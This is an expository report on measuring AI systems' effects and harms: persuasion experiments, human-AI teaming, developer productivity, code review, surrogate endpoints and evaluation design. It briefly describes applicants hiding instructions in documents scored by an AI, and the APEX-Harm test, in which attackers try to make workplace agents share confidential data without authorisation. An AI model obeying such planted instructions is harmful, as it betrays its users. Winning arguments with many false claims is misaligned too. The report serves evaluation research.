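*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a non-political control conversation. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

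The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in each expert group. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how many points each group moved participants towards the proposal, compared with the control.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's additional effect |
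|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight more hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

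The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

The limited AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of claims explains much of the AI's advantage. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together. Still, among both humans and AI systems, the groups that made more claims were more persuasive.

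Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong (correlation 0.05). This is a reason not to treat persuasiveness as a sign of safety, since an AI that wins arguments by making many claims can win with false ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. The amount was small, but giving up real money is stronger evidence than stating an opinion.

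Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers also found no remaining effect on a new donation decision.

The participants were paid volunteers discussing politics with strangers, so the results may not apply to officers who score applications against written criteria. A sensible precaution would be to record each officer's score before showing them the model's explanation. An organisation could then measure how often officers change their scores after reading it.

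### Human alone, AI alone and both together

A trial of an AI assistant should ideally compare people working alone, the AI working alone and people working with the AI. Suppose an organisation tests all three on 100 old applications whose outcomes it now knows:

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 70 |
| AI alone | 85 |
| Human with AI | 78 |

Without the middle row, which shows the AI working alone, the trial would show only that the assistant adds eight correct decisions. The full trial also shows that the pair makes seven more mistakes than the AI alone. This could happen if the human overrules the AI on 20 applications, correcting 6 mistakes, replacing 13 correct answers with wrong ones, and replacing one wrong answer with another. The organisation could count the 20 overrides without labels, but it would need the correct outcomes to learn that the overrides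 added more mistakes than they corrected.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Measured against the better of the two, working together tended to reduce performance when the AI was better and improve it when the people were better. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

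The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most used older kinds of AI. They also varied widely, so their average can't predict how well a particular team will do. But the pattern has a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on the technology. To improve on a strong AI, a person has to recognise which of its answers are wrong, and someone who is worse at the task than the AI may not be able to.

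Later trials with language models found that people may also fail to get good answers from a capable system. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. Working alone from the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some gave the model incomplete information, and others did not use its correct suggestions.

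The models dated from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but testing them without people would not show whether they do. An organisation whose staff will question a model in their own words has to include those staff in the test.

### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice from an AI system. Measuring it requires knowing which advice was wrong, because counting how often people follow advice would include good advice, which they should follow. Researchers often plant mistakes so that they know which advice is wrong without having to label all the system's work.

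Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with the option of consulting an LLM's recommendations (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The recommendations were all correct for one group and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. Average diagnostic scores were 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, even though all the doctors had been trained to use AI.

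The trial was small, and half the cases contained an error, much more than a good system would produce. Rare errors could do more harm per case, since people may stop checking a system that is almost always right, but they would affect fewer cases. The trial therefore doesn't show how much harm over-reliance would cause in a clinic.

An organisation could run a similar test with old applications by giving staff a few model scores that experts know to be wrong. Suppose staff follow 95% of correct scores and 80% of planted wrong ones. Overall agreement would be high, but staff would catch only one planted error in five. The organisation should use copies of the old applications so that a planted error can't affect a real applicant.

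### Software developers' felt and measured speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested AI tools on real programming work. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

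Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these figures mean:

| Measure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

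The survey and the measurement can both be done without ground-truth labels, but the survey would have misled the organisation even about the direction of the effect. The developers may have felt faster because the work took less effort, which an employer could also value.

The slowdown applied to a narrow group of developers who knew their code very well and worked on projects with high standards that the tools often didn't meet. The tools have also changed a great deal since early 2025.

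METR began a second trial in August 2025 using newer tools, with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither group's result rules out a small slowdown.

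METR also doubts that these estimates represent the developers' work as a whole. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some did not join, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Random assignment can't correct for these omissions. The missing tasks may be the ones where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than estimated.

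### Whether faster code is good code

A developer who finishes sooner may leave more work for someone else. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application with or without AI. In the second, different developers had to extend the resulting code without AI.

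AI reduced the median time in the first phase by about 31%. Developers in the second phase took about as long to extend code written with AI as code written without it, and the researchers found no significant difference overall in code quality. This is reassuring for small features, but a single later change can't show how a program will fare after years of additions.

The result on speed does not necessarily conflict with METR's first trial. Borg and colleagues gave participants unfamiliar code, and an assistant that explains or writes code probably helps more with such code than with a project the developer has maintained for five years. An organisation should therefore test AI on the kind of code its own staff work on.

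In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used an early OpenAI coding model, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. But it shows why asking developers whether their code is secure can't replace checking the code for flaws.

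### Outcomes that need no labels and effects that take longer

Researchers can measure several outcomes in these trials without knowing who was right, but measuring others requires correct answers, expert inspection or tests that reveal a fault.

| Can be measured without labels | Needs labels |
|---|---|
| Time taken | Number of defects and security flaws |
| How often people override the AI | Whether the overrides were right |
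| How often people change a decision after seeing its advice | Whether the changes were improvements |
| Changes in opinion and donations | Accuracy of the claims that caused them |

Random assignment makes the measures in the left column more useful than they are in ordinary records. Suppose officers are randomly assigned to see a model's score or not, and those who see it reject 12% of applications while those who don't reject 8%. If the difference is too large to be chance, the organisation can attribute it to the score. It still can't tell whether the additional rejections are mistakes. To find out, experts could examine a sample of applications from both groups without knowing which group each came from.

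Short trials also miss effects on what people learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The quiz came soon after the task, so the study does not show whether the gap lasts. If it does, measures of speed would not reveal it.

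Other effects may shrink or grow with experience. AI's influence on political opinions faded over several months. Staff may learn which of a system's answers to distrust, or they may check less as they get used to it. An organisation can't tell which will happen from a trial that lasts an afternoon, so it would have to repeat the planted-error test after several months of use.

Rare failures are unlikely to appear in small trials. Participants also usually work on copies or under supervision, which would stop the worst failures from causing damage.

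## Records from software teams that use AI

Software teams' records of ordinary work cover more people and longer periods than most trials. On GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, a developer saves a batch of related edits as a commit. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to check the changes. If they approve, someone merges the changes into the main program, which the team later packages as a release. Anyone who finds a problem afterwards can revert (undo) the changes. GitHub stores the names and dates, so a manager can count these events without deciding whether the code was correct.

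### What the counts stand in for

| Signal | What a manager hopes it reflects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes merged | Quality of the changes | Reviewers may be reading less |
| Share of changes reverted | Defects | Nobody may have found the defects, or developers may patch them instead |
| Review time | Effort needed to check a change | A short review may be careless, and a long one may be mostly waiting |
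| Human overrides | The AI system's mistakes | Staff may overrule correct outputs and accept wrong ones |
| Escalations to a person | Cases the system can't handle | A system that rarely escalates may be guessing |
| Rework | Poor first attempts | Fixes may repair older faults, and good code also needs changing when requirements change |
| Outages | Serious failures in use | They are rare and have many causes |

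A higher merge rate or a faster merge may mean better code or just quicker approval. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from five AI agents merged faster on average than those from people, possibly because the agents' changes were narrower. *On Autopilot?* (2026) points to less review as another reason. In its open-source data, pull requests that people made with AI closed fastest, and most closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

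Escalation counts are also ambiguous. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests, escalates 100 and gets 30 of the rest wrong. After an update, it escalates only 40 of the next 1,000 but gets 60 of the rest wrong. A manager who saw only the drop in escalations might think the assistant had improved, although its errors had doubled.

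Failure counts also need a denominator. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyses 479 events in which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. The companies rank differently by total events than by events per mile. If a software team's outages rise from 4 to 6 a year while it ships three times as many changes, its outage rate per change has halved. Its customers still suffer two more outages a year, so the team should look at both the count and the rate.

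### Designs that make records more informative

In a parallel run, the AI system receives the same live inputs as the existing process, but nobody acts on its outputs. A company could run an AI code reviewer silently for six months, find the changes that later caused outages, and check how many the AI had flagged. The company would also have to count the flags on harmless changes, because a reviewer that flagged everything would catch every change that caused an outage.

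A parallel run exposes customers to little risk, but it can't show how staff would react to the AI system. A reviewer who sees "no problems found" may read the code less closely, but a parallel run hides that message from reviewers. The design also works poorly for agents that take several actions in a row, because the first action never takes effect and the agent can't respond to its real consequences.

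In a staged release, a team gives the new system to a small share of users and gives it to more only if agreed signals stay within limits. This reduces the damage from an early failure, but the first stage may be too small to reveal one. If the old version fails on 1 request in 10,000 and the new one on 2, the team should expect only one extra failure in the new version's first 10,000 requests. After a million requests, it would expect about 200 failures instead of 100. The team should choose the first users at random and compare them with other users over the same hours, since volunteers and quiet periods can make a new version look safer than it is.

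Keen or skilled developers may adopt AI first, which can distort comparisons between those who use it and those who don't. Random assignment avoids this problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports three randomized experiments at companies, with 4,867 developers in total. Using an AI tool that suggests code raised the number of tasks developers completed by 26%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%.

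Even random assignment can mislead when both groups share reviewers. If developers with AI submit so many changes that everyone waits longer for a review, the group without AI slows down too, and the comparison will exaggerate AI's benefit. Assigning whole teams with separate reviewers would avoid this, but the result would be less precise because a company has fewer teams than developers.

When random assignment isn't possible, researchers can compare how two groups change over time. Suppose developers who adopt AI go from 10 merged changes a month to 16, while colleagues who don't adopt it go from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is 4 extra changes a month, because the colleagues' increase suggests that 2 of the adopters' 6 extra changes would have happened anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If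 developers adopt AI just as they start a busy project, the estimate will include the project's effect.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company encouraged AI use and set no budget limit on its main coding tools, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

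Developers active in a given month opened an average of 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company based its own target on merged pull requests per engineer, including months in which an engineer produced none, and that measure rose by a factor of 2.31.

He and colleagues attribute only part of the doubling in output to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using coworkers whose AI use had not changed as the control group. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at April 2026 levels of use. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest were not significant at the 5% level.

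The control group included some developers who had used AI. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the two main tools, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. When the researchers counted these 36 as adopters and corrected some adoption dates, the estimated effect grew.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though the public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks suggest that developers wrote more code, but they don't show whether the additional code was useful.

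### What happened to code review

The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
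| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%, although He and colleagues describe the merge rate, which fell from 91% to 85%, as essentially flat. Since output also doubled, the number of unmerged pull requests per developer more than tripled. Some may have been waiting for a decision when the data ended.

The fall in review time was also misleading, because it came from more pull requests bypassing written human review rather than from reviewers catching up. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to completion, and this figure then fell. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the same measure was about 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the surge.

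AI-labelled pull requests spent about 20% longer in human review than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. The open-source studies found faster merges for AI-assisted work, but they covered different projects and may have compared small AI changes with larger human ones. Neither result measures the quality of the reviews.

Less thorough review occurs at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. The median gap in human review between pull requests with and without detected AI use was 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use, and to 46% for the others. Pull requests without detected AI use may still include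 AI-written code that left no trace. Longer code can lower the number of comments per thousand lines even if reviewers write as many comments as before.

### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because careless review should let through more changes that someone later has to revert.

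The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall while the number of reverts rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the estimated number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times as high as without AI, while total pull requests were 1.8 times as high. The revert share would therefore have fallen by about a fifth.

The measure also counts the pull requests that revert a change rather than the ones that are later reverted. If an AI tool writes a faulty change and a developer reverts it by hand, the revert counts as human work. Comparing revert shares for AI-labelled and other pull requests therefore can't show whose code failed more often.

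Bug fixes per developer, a measure of rework, rose 2.6 times, more than pull requests overall. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or AI may have created new ones. The researchers did not have the company's issue tracker, which might have shown when each bug first appeared.

The researchers tried to separate these explanations by looking at what developers did in the week after merging a change. Developers who merged AI-labelled changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store of code for a project). But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were busier overall. The researchers put the excess for fixes at 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The test could easily miss defects, because it didn't check whether a fix touched the same files, and it left out fixes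 made by other people or after that week.

Studies of the code itself give more reason for concern. Earlier work by He and colleagues on open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor found a short-term gain in speed and a long-term increase in complexity. They also cite research in which developers rewrote or replaced agents' code more often than human code. Even when complex code works correctly, it is usually harder to change safely, and a revert rate doesn't measure that difficulty. The trial by Borg and colleagues found no clear sign of this difficulty, but it covered only one later change.

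### From lines of code to software people use

Extra code may have little value even if defects don't increase. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of AI use. It matched each AI adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier, because a control group from the same year might have included many people who used AI privately.

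They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that work alongside a developer; and agents that complete a task alone. The last column shows the combined effect of all three.

| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model's prediction | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting point | about +1,630% |
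| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +30% |

The predictions come from a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort, such as reviewing or testing. If output at one stage is multiplied by *G* and human effort at the next doesn't change, output at the next stage is multiplied by

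[0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

For autocomplete, *G* is 3.28 for lines of code, and the formula gives 1.54 for files. Even if AI produced unlimited code, the result could not exceed 1.59, because some later stage would still need human work. Demirer and colleagues chose the two underlying parameters to fit the five later figures, so the close match doesn't prove that human effort is the bottleneck.

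The 180% rise in commits also needs careful interpretation because it adds together separate estimates for the three generations, and the autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted the tool in 2022. Each estimate averages individual percentage changes, so people who made few commits before have a large effect on the result. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 20 to 22, the average rise is 105%, although their combined output rises by only 19%. Among adopters of agents that work alongside the developer, the least active quarter increased their own commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%.

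Releases are closer to what users receive, but they don't directly measure value either. A team that publishes monthly will have the same number of releases however much it improves each one. The estimate also excludes most developers, because they had made no release in the weeks before adoption.

Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at app stores too. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new apps also increased on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of each month's new apps during their first three months did not rise. They measured use by downloads on Google Play and Chrome, and by the number of ratings on Apple's store.

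The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers conclude that the additional apps did not even give users a better choice of niche products. This conclusion is a little too strong, because if the number of new apps doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still reach ten ratings.

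The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The stores also exclude software that companies write for their own use, and AI might save money there without adding any downloads. Still, the results show that an organisation can't treat a rise in coding activity as an equal rise in value. A team that counts commits should also check whether anyone uses the features it ships.

### What observation cannot settle

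People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. At the company with the doubling target, early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues. He et al. compared each developer with their own past, which accounts for stable differences between developers but not for a change in motivation or workload that began in the same month as adoption.

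The same problem affects comparisons between tools. Developers who adopted Claude Code increased their own commits by 199%, compared with 43% for GitHub's equivalent agent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code is the better tool or its users are more skilled at getting results from AI.

They tested for another bias by applying their method to Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted it. Docker may have made them more productive, or they may have adopted it when they were about to do more work anyway. A bias of that size would account for less than half of the effect of AI agents on commits, but a much smaller one could account for a good part of the 20% rise in releases.

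The two studies also disagree about why the gains grew over time. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of Claude Code became much more productive after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and they credit better models more than practice. In the company data, gains increased with each developer's accumulated use. When He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of new models, an invented release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded that they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of the general rise in AI use. The cause matters to an organisation choosing between training its staff and buying a newer model.

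Some harms take longer to appear than either study lasted. The share of AI-labelled pull requests at the company rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data ended the following April, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old. A security flaw in it could go unnoticed until someone attacked the system, and poor design might matter only when the company needed a major change.

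A team can make those failures easier to trace by recording, at each merge, which tool wrote the change and whether a person read it. If an outage occurs two years later, investigators can find the change that caused it and compare failure rates by tool and by whether a person read the code. Without those records, they may not know whether AI or the lighter review contributed to the outage.

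## How well the proxies track harm

Merge rates, agreement and benchmark scores are useful for judging safety only if harm falls when they improve. Medical researchers face a similar problem, because it can take years to learn whether a treatment keeps patients alive. They sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which changes sooner and they hope can stand in for survival.

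### When a proxy can replace an outcome

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats, so doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers first checked that the drugs suppressed each patient's irregular heartbeats, then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to a drug or a placebo. Of the 755 patients on a drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*).

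The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were the surrogate, but the death rate more than doubled. The irregular heartbeats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome. *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (2022) describes the usual check, in which researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome, adjust for the surrogate, and see whether the effect disappears.

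The same test applies to an AI system that scores applications. The treatment is replacing one human reader with the AI system, the surrogate is how often the two reviewers disagree, and the outcome is how often the organisation wrongly gives someone a contract. Suppose applications arrive in batches, with these rates of wrongful awards:

| Disagreement in the batch | Two humans | One human and an AI |
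|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 4% |
| High | 6% | 8% |

Disagreement predicts wrongful awards in both processes, but it fails Prentice's test because the process with the AI system makes more wrongful awards at the same level of disagreement. This may be because some applicants hide instructions in their documents. If disagreement is high in half of the human pair's batches but only a quarter of the batches handled by the pair with the AI system, the overall rates of wrongful awards are 4% and 5%, respectively. Adopting the AI system would then reduce disagreement but increase harm.

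A surrogate can pass Prentice's test and still be unsafe to use. The test relies on correlations, and *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that a surrogate can mislead even in a randomised trial. Researchers randomise the treatment but not the surrogate, so something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, experienced reviewers may agree more often and make fewer mistakes. Telling inexperienced reviewers to agree would raise agreement without giving them any experience, so they might make just as many mistakes as before.

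Prentice's test can also miss harm to individuals because it compares groups. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example that passes the test even though the treatment makes some people worse off. Later statisticians proposed stricter causal tests, but Pearl and Bareinboim found counterexamples to one of the best-known tests.

Regulators still use surrogates because waiting for outcomes also has drawbacks. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug early based on a surrogate, but many of these drugs never receive full approval after trials that measure clinical outcomes, according to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026). The paper also warns that a model can predict patients' outcomes well and still be a poor surrogate for judging treatments.

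### Judging a proxy by past changes

An organisation that often updates its software can check a proxy against its own history. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) treats each past update as a small clinical trial. For each one, the organisation needs the change in its test score and the change in the real outcome, which it measures by randomly giving some users the new version. The score is useful for approving future updates only if larger improvements in the score have come with larger improvements in the outcome.

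This differs from checking whether an automated judge agrees with people. A judge could mark every answer correctly even if the updates that raise its score don't help users. Schultzberg also proves that a proxy can pass Prentice's test within every trial and still not help predict which updates will work.

His main example is an invented customer-support system. Its test score is the share of replies that correctly resolve a problem, and the outcome is the share of customers who neither need a human nor get in touch again within seven days. The company has data on 200 past updates, and the score explains 60% of the variation in the outcome. Even with this fairly strong link, an update would have to raise the measured score by 2.94 percentage points for the chance that it fails to help customers to fall to 10%. The company could approve 14% of updates and reject 6% on the score alone, but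 would have to test the other 80% on real users.

Several things can distort the relationship:

- Noisy measurements make a good proxy look bad. In the support example, noise would reduce the apparent share of explained variation from 60% to 24%.
- A judge that treats the two versions differently can reverse a result. Schultzberg describes a judge that recognises 90% of good replies from the old version but 87% from the new one. A real improvement of 2 points then looks like a drop of 0.25 points, and testing more replies only makes the wrong answer more precise.
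- Mixing different kinds of update can make a useless proxy look good. If switching to a larger model raises both the score and the outcome, while rewording the prompt changes neither, the combined data will show a strong link. The score may still be no help in choosing between two prompts.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 real tests of headlines from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Changes in the rating explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, even though both measurements were fairly precise. To approve a headline without a live test, the method required its rating to rise by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to a live test. The result shows that measuring a proxy precisely can't make up for choosing the wrong one,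 but it doesn't show that model ratings are generally poor proxies, because a clear headline isn't necessarily a tempting one.

The check also has to continue after the company starts relying on the score. If the company stops measuring outcomes for the updates it approves, it won't notice when the score no longer predicts those outcomes. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of approved updates to a live test anyway.

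### A health programme that predicted cost

The choice of outcome can itself be wrong. US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm used at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same medical bills. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for a care management programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

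The reason was that care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm correctly predicted this lower spending, and the hospital then read it as a sign of better health. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

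The researchers found the fault because they had separate records of patients' health. Repeating the calculation would not have exposed it, because a fixed formula gives the same patient the same score every time, and neither would checking the predictions against actual costs. When the researchers trained a model to predict active chronic conditions instead of costs, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled.

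Even a prediction of the right outcome reduces harm only if it leads to better decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a randomised trial in which employment caseworkers largely ignored computer recommendations about which programme would most help each jobseeker.

### Why averages miss rare disasters

Suppose system A makes an error on 3% of tasks, and each error causes a loss of 1 unit. System B makes the same kind of error on only 1% of tasks, but also has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units.

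| System | Loss per task from ordinary errors | Loss per task from disasters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

An evaluator who only counts errors will choose B over A, because B fails on just over a third as many tasks. But B's average loss is about 34 times as high as A's.

Recording how much harm each error causes helps only if the test is large enough to include a disaster. In a test of 1,000 tasks, B has a 37% chance of causing no disasters, which would make it look three times as safe as A. It has another 37% chance of causing exactly one, which would make its measured average harm roughly right, and a 26% chance of causing two or more, which would make it look at least twice as harmful as it is.

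*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that this is a reason to limit safety claims to what the size of the test can support, not to dismiss safety tests. For common harms, existing public benchmarks may already be large enough. In one of the paper's examples, finding no failures in 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

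Evaluators also need to know how often each situation comes up in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that a 1% failure rate means something very different for a common kind of request than for a rare one. Suppose a coding assistant handles 50,000 routine edits and 20 changes to a live database each month, and fails on 1% of each. The organisation should expect 500 bad edits a month and one bad database change every five months. If a bad edit costs $10 and a bad database change costs $100,000, the expected monthly cost is $5,000 for edits and $20,000 for database changes. A benchmark that weighted the two kinds of task equally, or only by how common they are, would not show that the rarer failures cost more in total.

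The cost of a disaster is usually the least certain number in such a calculation, and changing it can reverse the conclusion. An average also treats a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 1, but an organisation that would go bankrupt if it lost 1,000 has good reason to consider the first worse.

### What existing measures cover

Few measures of AI systems come close to measuring losses. The October 2025 review *Measuring What Matters* collected 791 measures from 257 research papers. About 57% assess the model, and only 25% assess the interaction between users and the output. About 90% concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, so few cover other principles, including avoiding harm in general.

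The review distinguishes a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm that people experience. For example, one measure it covers is how often a model completes a sentence with offensive language. This is a hazard, but the measure doesn't record whether anyone saw the sentence or how it affected them. The review found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to harm that users later experienced.

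Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set a threshold. An organisation could compute most of these measures and still not know which results indicate a problem. The review's main searches covered papers published up to August 2023, so it provides little evidence about recent tests of AI agents. It also covers only measures of ethical principles, not software reliability.

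Combining several measures into one safety score can hide what they measure. HELM Safety averages results from five benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tested whether one of them, HarmBench, measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Several underlying dimensions predicted models' responses far better than one did, so two models with the same score may be safe in different ways.

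### Good work and unauthorised actions together

An agent can cause damage while completing a task correctly. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated workplaces with email, calendars, chat and between 115 and 328 files per task. The 12 models tested were given legitimate work in finance, consulting and law. An attacker with access to part of the workspace tried to make the agent do something its user had not authorised, such as sharing confidential information.

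The researchers scored the work and the attack separately. The table gives the average results for five of the models.

| Model | Quality of the work (0 to 1) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.877 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.792 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.790 | 8% |
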